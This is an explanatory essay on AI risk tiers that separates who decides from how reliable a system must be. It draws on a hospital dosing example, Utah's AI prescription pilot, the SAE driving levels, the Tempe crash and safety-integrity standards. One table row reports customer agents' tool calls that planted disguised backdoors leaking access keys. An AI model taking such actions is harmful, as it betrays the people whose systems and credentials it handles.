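# Decision Authority and Required Reliability in AI Risk Tiers

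## Levels, tiers and the two questions they may answer

Governments, companies and researchers often sort artificial intelligence (AI) systems into ordered classes called levels, tiers or thresholds. Each class has its own requirements, such as extra testing before release or human approval of what the system does. Such a scheme can specify whether people or the machine have the power to decide, how reliable the machine must be, or both. People easily confuse these two questions because the answers to both seem to indicate how careful to be.

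### One agent in three versions

A hospital could use an AI agent, an AI system with software tools that let it act as well as answer, to handle medication orders on a ward. The agent reads the patient's chart, works out the drug and the dose, and prepares the order for the pharmacy. The hospital can install it in three versions. In the drafting version, a pharmacist must sign the order before it goes through. In the veto version, the order goes through unless a pharmacist vetoes it within ten minutes. In the solo version, the agent acts alone.

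Anyone who knows the ward's procedures can say which version it has, and the answer doesn't depend on how good the agent is. A hospital could unwisely let a terrible agent act alone, or keep a superb one drafting indefinitely.

The procedures alone don't determine how rarely the agent may get a dose wrong. Suppose the ward places 500 orders a day and the agent gets one dose in a thousand wrong, which makes one wrong order every two days. With the same version of the agent, the hospital can probably tolerate that error rate for docusate, a stool softener, but probably not for rivaroxaban, a blood thinner that can cause dangerous bleeding at too high a dose.

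The hospital could also set the target first, allowing at most one wrong rivaroxaban dose per 100,000 to reach a patient, and still choose any of the three versions. A pharmacist who reads the orders will stop some mistakes, so an agent working alone has to make fewer to meet the same target. The two questions therefore affect each other, but knowing the version doesn't tell the hospital what the target should be.

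The ward agent is invented, but a similar system operates in Utah. Since January 2026, a company called Doctronic has run an AI there that renews existing prescriptions from a list of about 190 medicines, including docusate and rivaroxaban. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a physician reviews every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, as in the drafting version of the ward agent. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every decision only after the prescription has gone out, so the review is weaker than a veto. After that, physicians check 5–10% of renewals each month. According to Nonalgorithmic's November essay *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the counts of 250 and 1,000 run separately for each group of medicines.

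The plan specifies who reviews what and when, but it is much vaguer about reliability. The agreement lists the rate at which physicians agree with the AI as a benchmark, but the list sets no minimum. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), an April letter from two state officials, requires the system to show "consistent safety" before physicians move to reviewing afterwards, but it gives no figure either. Nonalgorithmic notes that Doctronic has since reported 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Without a required figure, we can't tell whether 97% is enough.

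Both questions came up in the argument that followed. Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked for a halt, worried that the AI would authorize refills without a clinician's oversight. The officials answered that a physician still approved every refill, which addresses who decides. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, raised the question of reliability in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). He does not oppose AI prescribing, but thinks the AI should have to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. The pilots have meanwhile grown. In *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, Bruce (2026) counted four companies in October, with two health systems signed on.

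A rule can also determine the human role without any reference to reliability. China requires review and approval of every prescription before dispensing, according to the comparative study *Performance of large language models in prescription review*. If the reviewer must be a person, the agent can only produce drafts, however accurate it becomes.

### Roles, reliability, severity and capability

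*Role allocation* is the division of deciding, acting, monitoring and intervening between people and a system. The ward agent's three versions are three role allocations. Most scales rank only one part of this, *decision authority*, the power to settle what happens. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses "human in the loop" for arrangements where people approve actions before the system carries them out. The drafting version fits that description, but the veto version does not, because the order goes ahead if nobody objects.

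*Required reliability* is how rarely a system must fail in a given use for the risk to be acceptable, and *achieved reliability* is how rarely it does fail in that use. Doctronic's 97% is a rough estimate of achieved reliability, because when the AI and the doctor disagree, the doctor may be wrong. In an earlier company study of 500 urgent-care visits, which Doctronic cited in its proposal to the state, the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. Experts who reviewed the mismatches judged the AI superior in 36.1% of them.

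*Severity* is how bad the outcome is if nobody catches a failure. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, so the worse a wrong dose would be, the rarer it has to be for the risk to stay the same. This is why the two drugs on the ward need different error rates. Utah's regulators track severity separately from the rate of disagreement, which does not show how serious the disagreements are. About three months into the pilot, all the reported disagreements between the AI and its supervising clinicians fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* status page.

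*Capability* is what a system can do at its best, whether or not it does so consistently or has permission to. It differs from decision authority as skill differs from permission. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, compares an agent to an employee who can do a job well but still needs approval first. It grades each agent on two five-level scales, one for what the agent can do and one for what the company allows it to do. The capability grade limits how much freedom the company may grant, but even a very capable agent may be given very little.

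The difference between capability and reliability is easier to miss, partly because ordinary usage blurs it. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues counts how competently a system performs a task as part of its capabilities. In practice, though, evaluators' measurements of capability can allow for frequent failure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, an AI evaluation group, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a success rate of 50%. That is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but an agent that got half its doses right would be too unreliable for a hospital to use on patients, even though it would show some capability at dosing.

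### What an ordered scale does

An ordered scale groups cases that differ in detail, ranks the groups and attaches duties to each. Grouping discards some of that detail so that a hospital with forty AI tools doesn't need forty sets of rules. The chip company NVIDIA, for instance, gives its models risk scores from 1 to 5. At the two lowest scores, engineering teams only document their test results. At 4, the head of the business unit must approve a detailed risk assessment, and at 5, an independent committee must approve it.

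The ranking matters because of the duties attached to it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that levels of autonomy help determine which kinds of oversight an agent needs. On their account, an agent that only executes a predefined workflow may need minimal oversight, while one that acts independently may need more rigorous safety verification and monitoring. Monitoring partly concerns human roles, while safety verification has more to do with evidence that the agent works, so a single level can easily end up with both kinds of duty attached.

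A *single scale* is one ordered set of levels in which each level fixes both the human role and the required reliability. Suppose the hospital makes drafting level 1 and allows one wrong dose in 100, makes the veto version level 2 and allows one in 1,000, and makes the solo version level 3 and allows one in 10,000. A scale like this could work on a ward that ordered only rivaroxaban. When people check less, the agent has to fail less often, so authority and required reliability rise together and one number can stand for both.

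The scale stops working once other drugs are included. A solo agent that orders docusate is at level 3 and must meet the strictest standard, though its mistakes hardly matter. An agent that drafts orders for injected potassium chloride, which can stop the heart, is at level 1 and faces only the loosest standard. The scale therefore puts the two in the wrong order. It worked on the rivaroxaban ward because severity never changed there. It would also work if severity always rose with authority, so that people gave the most freedom only to agents in the most dangerous jobs. When severity varies independently of authority, a single scale will be too strict with some systems and too lenient with others.

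There is some evidence that the stakes vary in this way. Anthropic scored 998,481 tool calls (single actions an agent takes through software) from customers' agents for autonomy and for risk, each on a scale from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions.

| Group of actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Send meeting reminders to participants | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Trade cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
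| Retrieve and display patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Move containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Plant disguised backdoors that leak access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

The meeting reminders score far higher on autonomy than the medical records but far lower on risk, so ranking these two agents by autonomy alone would put their risks in the wrong order. The backdoors score high on both, so higher autonomy doesn't always mean lower risk either.

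The figures need some care because Anthropic's own model, Claude, did the scoring, and the company suspects that many of the riskiest actions were tests. These groups also come from the extremes of the data, so they cannot show how closely the two scores track each other overall. The risk score mostly reflects how much harm an action could do if it went wrong, which makes it closer to severity than to required reliability. Still, a few real cases like the meeting reminders are enough to show that authority and stakes do not always match.

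### Three kinds of scheme

The schemes in use fall roughly into three kinds. An *autonomy scale* ranks systems by how much they do without human involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), for example, defines five levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A *capability threshold* is a stated ability that, once a model reaches it, calls for stronger safeguards against harm from that ability. Leading AI companies write such thresholds into their safety frameworks, mostly for abilities like helping someone build a biological weapon. A *risk tier* is a class of systems or uses that a law or policy subjects to a set of duties. South Korea's framework act on AI, for instance, sets requirements for "high-impact" systems in critical sectors.

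The names do not reliably indicate what a scheme measures. "Autonomy," for example, can mean two different things, and an agent could rank high on one and low on the other. Feng, McDonald and Zhang use it to mean the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user. They treat this as a design choice and show that a developer can vary it while the underlying model stays the same. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, use the word for an agent's capacity to operate without outside guidance, which sounds much more like an ability.

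Risk tiers have the same problem. Bengio and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers and found that they cover similar risks but use different risk tiers. As of February 2026, OpenAI and Meta both had a tier named "High". OpenAI required security controls and safeguards for a model in that tier, while Meta would not release such a model. Cohere graded the likelihood and severity of harm in context. Magic set numerical thresholds on capability benchmarks, which measure what a model can do rather than how often it may fail.

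Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically contain no quantitative risk thresholds. A few months earlier, the *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that developers lack clear methods for defining acceptable risk and for linking capabilities to it. The level of risk that a company accepts is often implicit in its responses, such as restricting access or delaying a release.

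None of this proves that the schemes confuse authority with reliability. A scheme may mix the two, keep them apart or measure neither, and only its text can settle which. One test is to imagine the ward agent at some level of the scheme and check whether that level determines if the agent may place an order without a pharmacist, and how many wrong doses in a thousand are too many. If the level determines both, it combines authority and reliability on a single scale. If it determines neither, the scheme may be ranking something else, such as what the model can do.

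## Who decides: allocating roles between people and machines

Whether the ward agent may place an order without a pharmacist is a question about decision authority. Engineers have been ranking ways to divide that authority between people and machines since at least the 1970s. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people could remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and listed ten ways to split a decision between the operator and a computer.

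### Ten levels for one decision

The best-known wording of the list comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). It reads roughly as follows, with the three versions of the ward agent alongside.

| Level | What the computer does | Ward agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | |
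| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | |
| 4 | Suggests one option | |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Drafting version |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Veto version |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Solo version |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Solo version |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Solo version |
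| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Solo version |

The version in which the agent acts alone could sit at any of the top four levels. The agent picks the dose at all four, and they differ mainly in how much the staff hear afterwards. Lower down, levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, while the step from 5 to 6 changes what happens if the person does nothing. The effect of moving up one level therefore depends on where in the list the step falls.

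No level includes an error rate, so the veto version is at level 6 however often the agent gets a dose wrong.

### Four kinds of work

The list's larger gap is that it mainly covers choosing an action and carrying it out, although a computer can also take over the work that comes before any choice. To fill this gap, Parasuraman and colleagues split automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

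On the ward, acquiring information means getting the patient's weight, kidney results and current medicines from the chart. Analysing it means estimating how well the kidneys work and checking for drugs that interact badly. Deciding means choosing the drug and dose, and acting means sending the order to the pharmacy.

Suppose two hospitals use the drafting version. At one, the pharmacist checks the chart before she signs. At the other, the pharmacist relies on a half-page summary written by the agent. Both agents are at level 5, because neither can place an order without a signature. But if the summary leaves out a recent drop in kidney function, the second pharmacist may approve a dose of rivaroxaban that the first would have rejected. In that case, the agent would have determined much of the outcome by choosing what the pharmacist saw, even though she had the authority to decide.

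"Who decides" is therefore at least four quantities, one for each function, and they don't always combine into a ranking. An agent that does more than another on all four functions is clearly more automated. But if one agent gathers and analyses all the data but only lists options, while another uses data a nurse typed in but places the order itself, we can rank them only after deciding how much each function counts.

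Parasuraman and colleagues also defined their levels of automation without reference to reliability. In their procedure, a designer proposes a level for each function and first checks how it would affect the people involved, for example whether they would become complacent or lose their skills. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious a bad outcome would be. Low reliability can be a reason to choose a lower level.

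### Acting, monitoring, intervening and answering for the result

Decision authority is also easy to confuse with the other parts of role allocation. In the drafting version, the pharmacist decides and the agent acts, since the agent sends the order after she signs it. A hospital could reverse this by having the agent choose the dose and a nurse enter it.

Monitoring and intervening can just as easily fall to different people. In a hospital, a student nurse who watches the agent's orders may spot a wrong dose but have no power to cancel it, while the head of IT, who can shut the agent down at any time, may never look at an order.

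Accountability, meaning who must answer for the result, depends more on law and contracts than on the software, and assigning it doesn't change who chose the dose. In the veto version, the agent's supplier could agree to pay for every wrong dose, even though a pharmacist had ten minutes to stop each one. The hospital could also discipline the pharmacist for the same errors.

### Authority on paper and in practice

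*Nominal authority* is the authority a person has on paper. *Effective authority* is the authority the person has the time, information and skill to use. The two can differ widely even where procedures look strict.

If 500 orders are spread evenly over a day, a new one arrives about every three minutes, so the pharmacist has three or four ten-minute veto windows open at any moment. If the orders bunch up after the morning round, at 100 an hour, she will have about 17 open at once. Even at the steady rate, if she spends half an hour on an emergency, about seven orders will arrive and go through before she gets back. The hospital's records will show that she vetoed none of them, which could mean that she agreed or that she was out of the room. The hospital could hold each order until she has opened it, but then the agent would work much like the drafting version.

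A signature doesn't guarantee that the reviewer checked the order. A reviewer who approves 400 orders an hour has nine seconds for each. If checking the chart properly takes 90 seconds, she can check only 40 orders an hour and approves the other 360 without a proper check. Formally, she has full authority because no order goes through without her approval, but in practice the agent works alone on nine orders in ten.

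An off-switch lets someone decide whether the agent runs at all, but not what happens to a particular order. It also helps only if someone knows there is a reason to press it. If a software update raised the agent's error rate from one dose in 1,000 to one in 50, this ward would have ten wrong orders a day. If nobody were watching the orders, staff might not learn of the problem until a patient was bleeding.

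Skill disappears more slowly. A pharmacist who has not calculated a dose herself for two years still has the right to overrule the agent, but she may no longer know when she should.

### Driving as a division of work

Cars provide a long public record of what happens when people use such a scale. SAE International, a professional body for engineers, published its levels of driving automation (J3016) in 2014, and designers of scales for AI agents have since copied the format. The 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, divides the work of operating a car into steering, controlling speed, and noticing and responding to whatever is on the road. It adds the fallback, which is what a person or machine must do when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for.

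| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional | System | System | A person who must be ready | Limited |
| 4: high | System | System | System | Limited |
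| 5: full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The driver's role changes most between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the car may steer and keep its speed for hours, but the driver must watch the whole time because the car may make a mistake without warning. At Level 3, the driver can look away but must take over when the system signals. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over. If the passenger is asleep when the motorway ends, the car stops safely on its own.

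A person's power to intervene also changes. A Level 3 system must give up control as soon as the person asks, but a Level 4 system may delay, for instance if the car is in a fast convoy with gaps too small for a human driver to manage.

The SAE levels leave out strategic choices such as where to go and when to leave, so a Level 5 car can still have a passenger who picks every destination. Even for the driving itself, the levels depend more on who performs it than on who decides. In SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, described a driverless car that is stuck behind a double-parked vehicle and would have to cross a double yellow line to pass. A person in a control room can steer the car around with a joystick, which makes it Level 3, or send it instructions and let it do the manoeuvre itself, which makes it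 Level 4. In both cases, that person decides that the car should cross the line.

### What the levels are not meant to say

SAE International explicitly warns that its scale imposes no requirements and implies nothing about how well a system performs. A feature that does not meet the definition of Level 4 because it sometimes needs remote help is not "unsafe" for that reason.

The manufacturer assigns a driving feature's SAE level according to what it designed the feature to do, and SAE holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish the level. A person who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature still counts as the one who is ready to take over. The levels therefore deliberately record nominal rather than effective authority.

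SAE also insists that the numbers are labels and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2 or 3. SAE is right about merit, but the levels do have an order, because each one gives the system at least as much of the work as the one before. The same document lists a "step-wise progression through the levels" among the changes SAE made when it adapted an earlier German scheme, which somewhat encourages readers to treat the numbers as a ranking.

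The SAE scale merges the person's role with the conditions in which the car can drive. Levels 4 and 5, for example, give the person the same role and differ only in where the car can drive. SAE calls the role and the driving conditions independent in principle, but "collapses these two axes" to keep the scheme simple. As a result, airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car that can handle open roads and bad weather needs far more advanced technology.

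The level shows whether a person must watch the road, but it doesn't include a reliability requirement, such as a maximum number of crashes per million miles. The two are indirectly linked, because a manufacturer that tells people they can look away implies that the car can cope without them. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a guide on the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith's website, treats the level and the driving conditions together as a promise to the public about what the feature can do. Wendling said more bluntly that a car isn't Level 3 if it does all the driving "except sometimes it screws up" and people have to keep watching. Neither source specifies how often a car would have to fail to break the promise or fall short of Level 3.

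A very reliable feature can stay at Level 2 permanently. Koopman points out in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that a car that crosses the United States without the driver touching anything is still Level 2 if the manufacturer meant the driver to supervise. Manufacturers can have good reasons to keep a feature at Level 2. S&P Global Mobility (2026) expects advanced supervised features to spread much faster than Level 3 between 2026 and 2030, partly because Level 3 carries more legal exposure and is harder to validate.

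### How the levels became a ladder

Many carmakers liked the idea of a progression from Level 0 to Level 5, according to Robohub's *NHTSA/SAE's levels of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths*, because it suggested that the driver-assistance features they already knew how to build put them on the right course. But vehicles didn't develop in that order. The first in commercial service was a slow shuttle called the Navia, which had no controls for a driver and would count as Level 4. SAE added its warning about the numbering in the second version of the standard, but people kept treating the levels as a progression. In May 2026, The Regulatory Review's *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* opened an interview by describing them as "different levels of autonomous capabilities", as if they measured a machine's skill rather than how the work is divided between driver and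 machine.

The confusion also worried the industry. Auto Innovators (2022), the American carmakers' trade group, complained in a letter to SAE that consumers and policymakers kept misunderstanding how Level 2 differs from the levels above it, especially what the person in the driver's seat has to do. SAE tries to prevent this with a public chart. According to the version in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from an education campaign, users of Level 2 features are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals".

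Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks more explanation of J3016's automation levels won't help. In Streetsblog SF's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021), he called the levels "hopeless for general public education". He also argued in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021) that a car that met only J3016's requirements for Level 2 or 3 would probably be unsafe. For example, a Level 2 motorway feature may meet the definition even if drivers can switch it on on a city street.

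Koopman's most serious complaint is that companies can use the levels to avoid regulation. Many American states regulate automated vehicles only from Level 3 up, and the level depends on the manufacturer's intentions. A company can therefore have a person supervise what is nearly a robotaxi, call it Level 2 and escape those rules. Koopman calls this the Level 2 loophole, and he notes that the supervisor might even be in an office, watching ten vehicles at once. He has argued that governments should keep the levels out of safety regulation. As a quicker fix, he proposed in *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024) that lawmakers treat any supervised car that can make turns at junctions like a Level 3 car.

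Wendling defended the standard as a convention that could have been different but is comprehensive and coherent. Without it, she said, critics would have no shared language for their arguments. She described it as an engineering document that is "not really aimed at the general public". She also rejected labels like "Level 2+", since the person in the seat either has to watch the road or doesn't. She expected that a company selling a Level 2 feature as Level 3 would face serious liability and that its competitors would expose it.

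Her defence of the definitions is convincing, but two parts of her answer are weaker. SAE's guiding principles call for the document to be useful in law, media and public discourse, so SAE bears some responsibility for public confusion. And although liability discourages companies from claiming too high a level, the loophole rewards them for claiming one that is too low. Still, much of the fault lies with the lawmakers. They used a label for who watches the road to decide which cars need safety oversight, which makes sense only if the people watching can reliably prevent crashes.

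There are good reasons to doubt that human supervisors can step in reliably when a machine fails. Koopman asks readers to imagine a car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs in a row. A driver who has seen that is unlikely to be ready to brake when the car runs the thousandth. If the car missed every second sign, the driver would stay alert or turn the feature off. So a more reliable system can leave its supervisor with less authority in practice, even though the supervisor's formal role has not changed.

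### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The operator had been at work for about 19 minutes. She was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone at the start of the trip, and looked up about one second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph. At that speed, a car covers about 17 metres in a second, roughly the distance it needs to stop even if the brakes come on at once.

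Little else protected the pedestrian from the system's mistakes. METRO Magazine reported that the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking were off while Uber's system was running. Uber also hadn't programmed the system to recognise jaywalkers, according to investigators' documents that Fortune (2019) described.

On paper, the operator had all the power she needed, with a steering wheel, a brake and the job of using them. Unlike the reviewer with nine seconds per order, she also had time to look at the road. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. But it also found that failings at Uber contributed, including inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor oversight of its operators. A company that relies on a person as its main safeguard has to check that the person is doing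 the job.

The SAE level would not have shown any of this, including whether the operator was watching. Under the 2021 wording, a test car takes the level of the product its maker intends to build, so a car meant for driverless service counts as Level 4 even while an operator has to supervise it. A company could also cite the operator's presence and call the same car Level 2, which SAE considers an error.

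### Separate answers in the UK

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with safety and the human role in separate steps. A minister may authorise a vehicle for self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, "safely and legally", in the places and circumstances where it is meant to do so. The minister applies this test with the help of a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, as SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains.

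The authorisation must then state who has to be in the car. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* quotes the two options for each self-driving feature, "user-in-charge" and "no-user-in-charge". A motorway feature that hands over to a person at the exit would need a user-in-charge, and a driverless taxi would not. Both features must pass the same safety test. Under J3016, they would have different levels, neither of which would include a safety standard.

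The Act also separates the power to intervene from accountability. A user-in-charge is in position to take control but is not driving, and with some exceptions commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. In Tempe, the operator was responsible for a car she was not driving. Under the Act, a company is accountable for how an authorised vehicle behaves, and Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* describes a new liability regime for these companies and their senior managers.

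The separation isn't complete. A vehicle travels "autonomously" under the Act only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that needs a supervisor therefore fails the self-driving test, however rarely it makes a mistake. The test is partly a rule about roles, and it stops a company from using a nominal supervisor to make up for a car that can't drive safely alone.

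When a car hands control back to a person, the human role affects what the machine must be able to do, because the longer the person takes to respond, the longer the car has to drive safely without them. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft safety principles, leaves this transition to other parts of the regulations.

The government is still putting the Act into effect. The rules on permits for automated passenger services came into force on May 15, 2026, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. In June, the transport minister Lightwood (2026) announced in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the consultation would stay open until September and that the principles would go to Parliament in 2027. The government also plans to implement the full Act that year. As of June,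 it had not yet consulted on the details of how authorisation will work.

The draft sets the standard for authorised cars at the minimum the Act allows, which is equivalent to careful and competent human drivers. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this was too low. The department replied that it is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The draft describes the standard in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, and doesn't set a maximum rate of crashes or other failures.

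## How reliable a system must be, and how that is shown

Safety standards in some other fields have included maximum failure rates for decades, but the UK's draft principles do not include any. Engineers in those fields have learned that choosing a number is much easier than showing that a system meets it. People also use "reliability" to mean four different things, which adds to the difficulty.

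### Four meanings of "reliable"

Suppose the hospital decides that the ward agent, working alone, may get at most one rivaroxaban dose in 10,000 wrong. This is the required reliability. The agent gets one dose in 1,000 wrong, which is its achieved reliability. Nobody at the hospital knows that figure, because they have only a trial in which pharmacists checked 300 orders and found no mistakes.

*Assurance* is the strength of the evidence that a system meets its required reliability. Completing 300 orders without an error provides very little assurance, because an agent that gets one dose in 1,000 wrong would do so 74% of the time.

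The required reliability, the achieved reliability, and the hospital's assurance can change independently. If the hospital moves the agent to docusate, the required reliability falls, but the agent performs no better. If the supplier installs a better model, the achieved reliability improves, but the hospital loses most of its assurance because its pharmacists tested the old model.

An agent can be capable of a task without being reliable at it. Suppose the agent finds the right dose in 60% of attempts for a patient with failing kidneys who takes nine other medicines. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five is right (pass@5) is 99%, while the chance that all five are right (pass^5) is only 8%. The agent scores very well on pass@5, and it can solve a problem that many doctors would find difficult. But a patient gets one dose, which will be wrong 40% of the time.

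Conversely, a simple dosing calculator can't handle the hard case, but it may never get an easy one wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues for this reason that improving a system's capability doesn't automatically improve its reliability.

A failure rate also needs a unit and a set of conditions. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) defines reliability as consistent performance of specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period. For a dosing agent, "99.9% reliable" could mean one wrong dose in 1,000 or one day with an error in 1,000. An agent that achieves either rate with adults may not achieve it with premature babies.

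### Working back from the harm

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic and software systems that keep machinery and plants safe. Engineers who use it start with the harm and work back to the failure rate they can allow. Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor gets out of control about once every five years and would cause an explosion if nothing stopped it. If the company will tolerate one explosion in 10,000 years, an automatic shutdown may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed.

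The standard sorts such requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with one set of bands for functions needed no more than once a year, such as the reactor shutdown, and another for functions that work often or all the time.

| Level | Dangerous failures per occasion, for rare use | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
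| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The reactor shutdown needs SIL 3. Aviation is stricter for its worst failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

The hospital's target looks loose next to these numbers. If all 500 of the ward's daily orders were for rivaroxaban, one wrong dose in 10,000 orders would mean one every 20 days, or 480 hours. Even SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, which is about 200 times stricter. The comparison is rough because many wrong doses do no harm, but a low error rate per order can still mean a high rate per hour.

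The bands suit hardware best, because valves and circuits wear out at rates that engineers can look up and combine. Software doesn't wear out, and a bug gives the same wrong result whenever the same conditions come up. For software, IEC 61508 therefore mostly prescribes design and testing methods, which become more demanding at higher levels. The US military's system safety standard also requires more rigorous work on riskier software. A "SIL 3" label on a program thus mainly describes how rigorously it was designed and tested, and its failure rate may never have been measured.

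### A rating that assumes a driver

ISO 26262 is an adaptation of IEC 61508 for cars, as Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) note in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*. Engineers rate each hazard in three ways:

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that people may not survive.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. E4 covers situations that make up more than a tenth of driving time.
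- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures how easily the people involved can avoid the harm. At C1, at least 99% of drivers could do so, at C2 at least 90%, and at C3 fewer than that.

The three ratings together give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, or no special level if ordinary quality control is enough. D, the strictest, calls for the most rigorous development and a target of less than one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours.

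A lane-keeping fault that sometimes pulls the car sideways on a motorway could be fatal (S3), and many people spend a lot of time on motorways (E4). If nearly every driver could hold the wheel straight, the hazard is C1 and the rating is ASIL B. If only nine in ten could, the rating rises to ASIL C. If the manufacturer removes the steering wheel and sells the car as a driverless taxi, nobody on board can correct the fault, so the hazard becomes C3 and the rating ASIL D, although the fault and its consequences are the same.

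ISO 26262 therefore ties the requirement to the human role. A lower ASIL can depend on having a driver there to react, who is assumed to be fit to drive and taking due care. Uber's operator in Tempe had a steering wheel and a brake, but she was looking down. Still, because controllability has its own score, an engineer can see how much the rating relies on the driver.

### The number of trials it takes

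The obvious way to show that a system meets a reliability requirement is to run it many times and count the failures, but the arithmetic, though simple, is rather discouraging.

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough clean trials that a system failing at rate *p* would get through them no more than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* of about 3/*p* when *p* is small. The ward would need:

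| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Time at 500 orders a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About 20 months |

A pharmacist would also have to check each of those orders properly, because an unnoticed error counts as a success. For the aviation target, the rule requires three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, which would take a single aircraft about 340,000 years of non-stop flying.

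A system that is reliable enough can still easily fail the test. If the agent's true error rate is one in 20,000, half the hospital's target, it still has a 78% chance of making at least one mistake in 30,000 orders. One mistake doesn't prove that the agent is too unreliable, but the hospital would then need about 47,000 orders in total, with no second mistake, to reach the same confidence.

The same rule shows how much Utah could learn from the early stages of its prescription pilot. Suppose each patient in a medicine group has one renewal and physicians find no harmful errors in the first 250. That would support a claim that the harmful error rate is below about 1.2%. If they also found none in the next 1,000, the limit would fall to about 0.24%, or one in 420. These stages could catch an AI that was bad at the job, but they couldn't show that harmful errors were as rare as one in 10,000.

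### When failures are not independent

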